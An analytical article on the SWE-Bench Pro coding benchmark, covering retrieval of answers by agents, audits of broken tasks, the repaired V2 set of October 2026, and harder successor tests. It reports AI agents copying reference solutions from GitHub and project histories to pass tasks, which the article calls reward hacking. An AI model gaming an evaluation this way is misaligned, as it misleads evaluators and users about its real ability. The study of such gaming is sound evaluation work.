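Opus 4.8 lost far fewer tasks than it had looked up. It had solved about 637 tasks (87.1%), including about 401 (63% of those) that it looked up. With the routes closed it solved about 534, a net loss of 103. Even if it solved all 330 of the other tasks in the closed runs, it must also have solved at least 204 of the 401, just over half. If it did exactly as well on those 330 as before, it solved 298 of the 401, or about three quarters. So the model could probably have solved most of the tasks it looked up. It may have solved some of them from memory, though, since closing the web doesn't remove what it learned in training.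 The closed runs also cut off ordinary documentation, which might explain part of the loss.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it sells a model that competes with Claude and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative to tests built from public code. But the results were unfavorable to Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop of any model in the study. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points when both could look up answers and by 19 when neither could.

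### How much of the rise was retrieval?

Jain's title says that reward hacking (scoring well in a way the test-makers did not intend) is "swamping" the gains in intelligence. The best support comes from SWE-bench Multilingual, because Jain gives full figures for both Claude models at their maximum setting. With open access, the score rose from 76.3% for Opus 4.6 to 91.2% for Opus 4.8. Closing access removed about 60% of that apparent improvement, as the score then rose only from 76.1% to 82.0%.

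For SWE-Bench Pro, Jain reports the change for Opus 4.6 but not its score, so the same subtraction isn't possible. A rough substitute is to compare CAIS's 56.7% for Opus 4.6 with the 73.0% for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's closed runs, a gain of 16 points. Anthropic's figures for the two models, 53.4% and 69.2%, also differ by 16 points. The first comparison mixes two scaffolds, so the match may be luck, but it suggests a substantial improvement that doesn't depend on retrieval. In Cursor's open runs, retrieval added about 14 points on top of that, so "swamping" seems too strong a word for SWE-Bench Pro.

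The 63% also can't be assumed to apply to Anthropic's published scores. Its 69.2% for Opus 4.8 is lower than what Cursor got even with web access blocked. Anthropic may have blocked the same routes, or its scaffold may have been weaker in other ways. The SWE-bench section of its June system card gives the reasoning effort and the number of trials, but not whether the agent could reach the web or the project's history. It is therefore unknown how much retrieval contributed to the 80.3% for Mythos 5.

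How often agents retrieve answers varies with the model and the instructions. Jain found that attempts to retrieve answers became more common when Cursor told the agents to keep working without stopping. GPT models generally had smaller drops in score than the newer Claude models, so an open test would tend to favour Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each lost between 2.6 and 3.8 points at their higher settings, with no sign that the newer model relied more on retrieval.

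In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. It replaced the test with DeepSWE, made by the data company Datacurve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73. Fable 5 came first with 77. In the old index GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. OpenAI's own runs of SWE-Bench Pro had given it 58.6%. Copying by rival models can't explain a score as low as 31, because it would raise their scores without lowering GPT-5.5's. Something in how Artificial Analysis ran or graded the test must account for much of the difference from OpenAI's figure.

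## What audits found wrong with the tasks, and the repaired version of October 2026

Defects in the tasks can raise or lower a score, unlike copied answers, which only raise it. A faulty test may pass an incomplete patch or fail a correct one. Scale AI had tried to prevent both errors with human checks and the requirements in its task descriptions. The first detailed evidence that these measures hadn't worked appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026.

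### Early warnings

An independent auditor had Claude examine 100 random public tasks and then urged people not to switch to the benchmark. In many cases the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with only an invitation token and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so an agent could pass without implementing the main part of the change. The auditor guessed that Scale AI had collected any commit that changed a test file, even if the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit the new code.

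The auditor also criticized inflated requirements, which describe parts of the reference patch that no test checks. These details make a task easier without making its grading fairer.

One faulty task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching a program's features on and off. Its developers wrote an "is not one of" rule that behaved like "is one of" and later corrected it, but the benchmark's test predates the correction. The test checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false". An agent that writes the rule correctly gets "true" and fails the task. Another developer reviewed the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

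In May 2026 Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, tried to measure the grading errors. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's own site gives 8% and 25% for SWE-Bench Pro.

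Those rates come from about 900 runs but only 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could move them by several points. Datacurve was also promoting a rival test, and its site describes SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as "single-file changes", although Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files per task. But larger audits soon found the same kinds of fault.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI began its own audit with an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for each public task. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

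In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a competent developer would fill by reading the code. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

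OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are new names for the "narrow" and "wide" tests of its Verified audit. Low-coverage tests, the third kind, check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Misleading prompts, the fourth, point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder describes an Open Library task whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two.

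The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers judged them the main defect in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Low-coverage tests are easy to miss in a search that starts from failures, because the agent passes them. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither count includes defects that the filter missed.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI had told others to adopt the test. OpenAI named no replacement but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the verdicts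 or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

### Why 70% was not the ceiling

Agents can pass tasks that auditors judged broken, so finding 30% of the tasks broken does not mean scores can't exceed 70%. Mythos 5 had already scored 80.3%, which is about 587 of 731 tasks. OpenAI's agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, leaving 531, so at least 56 of Mythos 5's passes were on tasks they judged broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were.

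Low-coverage tests explain only part of this, by making some tasks easier to pass. Even if Mythos 5 solved every sound task and every low-coverage one, about 26 of its passes must have come from tasks with other defects by the first count, and about 36 by the second. As on Verified, an agent can pass such a task by guessing well or by knowing the fix. A "broken" task therefore has an unreliable grade but may still be passable, so subtracting 30% from a published score wouldn't correct it.

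### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI released a repaired public set in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI reviewed all 731 tasks. Da had also worked on the original benchmark.

1. The team repaired 40 containers, some of which had test files mixed into the reference patch.
2. An automated audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised them to bring the instructions into line with the tests, and kept going until about 700 of the 731 passed the audit.
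3. Two more audits flagged 200 tasks. In one, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. In the other, four agent set-ups attempted every task and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags. In the end the team repaired 68 of these tasks, left 43 as they were and discarded 89.
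4. A final review edited 340 tasks across the whole set, mostly in the files that run the tests.

The 200 flags in the third round and the 200 tasks in OpenAI's count come from separate audits. OpenAI kept its list private, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the two overlap.

The engineers followed a fixed rule that the instructions must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but must not explain how the reference patch achieves it. They did not change tests to suit the instructions, and when the fault lay in the tests, they normally discarded the task. To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed. This is a much better check than asking another reviewer whether the instructions look clear.

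The result is a set of 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues count each changed task once, under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading set-up or container | 228 | 19 |
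| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, two thirds of the original set, compared with OpenAI's 30%. About half of those changes concern the grading set-up, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite and crashed for lack of memory. The first four rows, which are closest to OpenAI's categories, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. The match is encouraging, though many of the 119 repairs only added a short clarification, and OpenAI might not have called all of those tasks broken. Engineers revised 387 tasks in the second round, but the table shows changed instructions in fewer than half that number, perhaps because it starts from a version that already included some of those revisions.

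A task from Vuls, a security scanner, shows what a typical repair does. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name can't be read, the hidden test requires the name of its folder without the ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original instructions left out this rule, so agents reported `Sample.app` and failed, as most programmers would have. After the team added the rule, all five systems it compared solved the task, which no set-up had solved before.

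The team also addressed the problem of agents looking up answers. During the second round, a leading model, unnamed in the paper, copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 is close to the net loss of 103 that Cursor's study found for Opus 4.8. In V2, agents can't access the web or the published fix in the project's history, and the grader tests only their patch, in a fresh copy of the project. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can still include answers a model remembers from training.

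### Scores on the repaired set

The best agents now solve almost all of the tasks. The table lists eight of the paper's eleven systems, each combining a model, a reasoning setting and a scaffold. The Hard split consists of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed.

| Model | V2 (642 tasks) | 95% interval | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 98.0% |
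| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9% | 88.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks. Its score is 19 points above Mythos 5's on the original set, but the paper gives no V2 score for Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they reran the same 19 agents after fixing these, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The ranking on SWE-Bench Pro may have changed more, because some models had gained much more than others from looking up answers.

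The repair process may also have slightly favoured Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because the judge model searched their attempts for unfair failures. Engineers therefore had a good chance of catching any task that wrongly failed those two, but were more likely to miss one that wrongly failed only Gemini. The advantage can't have been very large, since the better of the two GPT-5.6 models in the results came sixth.

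The Hard split spreads out the systems' scores, but those scores are imprecise. One task is worth two points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The split also leaves out many tasks that some models fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 21 Hard tasks and only about 12 of the other 591. Claude Sonnet 5 did better on the Hard tasks, failing six, but worse on the others, failing about 38.

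### What a nearly solved test is still good for

Dan and colleagues argue that V2 remains useful even though the best models solve almost all of its tasks. Many people use smaller or cheaper models, whose scores on it still differ. Companies that sell agents can also use it to check new versions for faults, because a version that fails a task every recent system solves probably has something wrong with it.

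They also argue that sound tasks allow fair comparisons of cost. They ran three models with openly available weights in three scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than two points, but Inkling's by 7.5. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another for nearly the same score, a difference that would matter to a buyer. The small effect on scores may not carry over to harder work, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solve more than 95% of these tasks and have little room to improve.

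None of this helps to rank the leading models. According to the paper, even the Hard split doesn't separate the top four, and separating them would take harder tasks than the public set contains.

### A second repair

Another team released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, at about the same time. According to Dan and colleagues, that team started from problems that others had reported, including those in OpenAI's audit, and refined 102 tasks. It blocked a list of websites that host code, whereas V2 blocks everything except the connection to the model. With these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes, a drop of about 23 points if the model attempted all 731 tasks.

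SWE-Bench Pro Verified checked its repairs with trial runs by models, while V2 used engineers who hadn't seen the code fix. The engineers are the safer check, because a model that remembers the fix may pass even if the new instructions are still incomplete. This comparison comes from the V2 team, which naturally stresses the strengths of its own method.

### Harder tests of late 2026

A score of 99% on V2 means an agent can implement a complete specification well enough to pass the tests. Other benchmarks published in the same months require more, and the same models do much worse on them.

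Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to grade whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch. METR had measured the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge on the older Verified set. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of well-known projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria themselves. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. A patch gets zero if it misses any criterion the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns points for quality. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch leaves unrelated files alone. If an agent chooses different function names from the reference patch, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to fit, which avoids the naming problem that spoiled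 many SWE-bench tasks.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed ordinary tests. It failed the maintainer's criteria because, if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

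The second version of the test has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score at launch, 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. These are average quality scores rather than shares of tasks solved, so the share of acceptable patches is at least that high and probably higher. The gaps between models are more informative. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra are less than a point apart on V2, but on FrontierCode 2.0 the two score 17.7% and 42.8%, respectively.

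Other tests are harder because the work is longer. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products for the coding platform Replit through a long series of feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the checks, but at most 65% of their finished products worked completely. Each product had about 32 checks, so if failures were random, an agent that passed 98% of all checks would deliver a flawless product only about half the time.

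Real-SWE is the benchmark most similar to the commercial set of SWE-Bench Pro, which the V2 repair did not cover. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from the private code of real companies. One asks the agent to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, some customers are exempt, and the agent has to work out from the code and the connected services how tax should be applied. As on SWE-Bench Pro, hidden checks determine whether the result works, but the instructions don't list the functions to write.

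Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts at these tasks (38.8%), compared with 99.1% on V2. Specific Labs ran each model eight times on each of the ten tasks. With so few tasks, adding or removing one could move the score by several points, but that alone can't explain a gap of 60 points. Other possible causes are that the code is private, the instructions are shorter, and some tasks span several services. Running the same tasks with full specifications would show how much of the difficulty lies in working out what to build.
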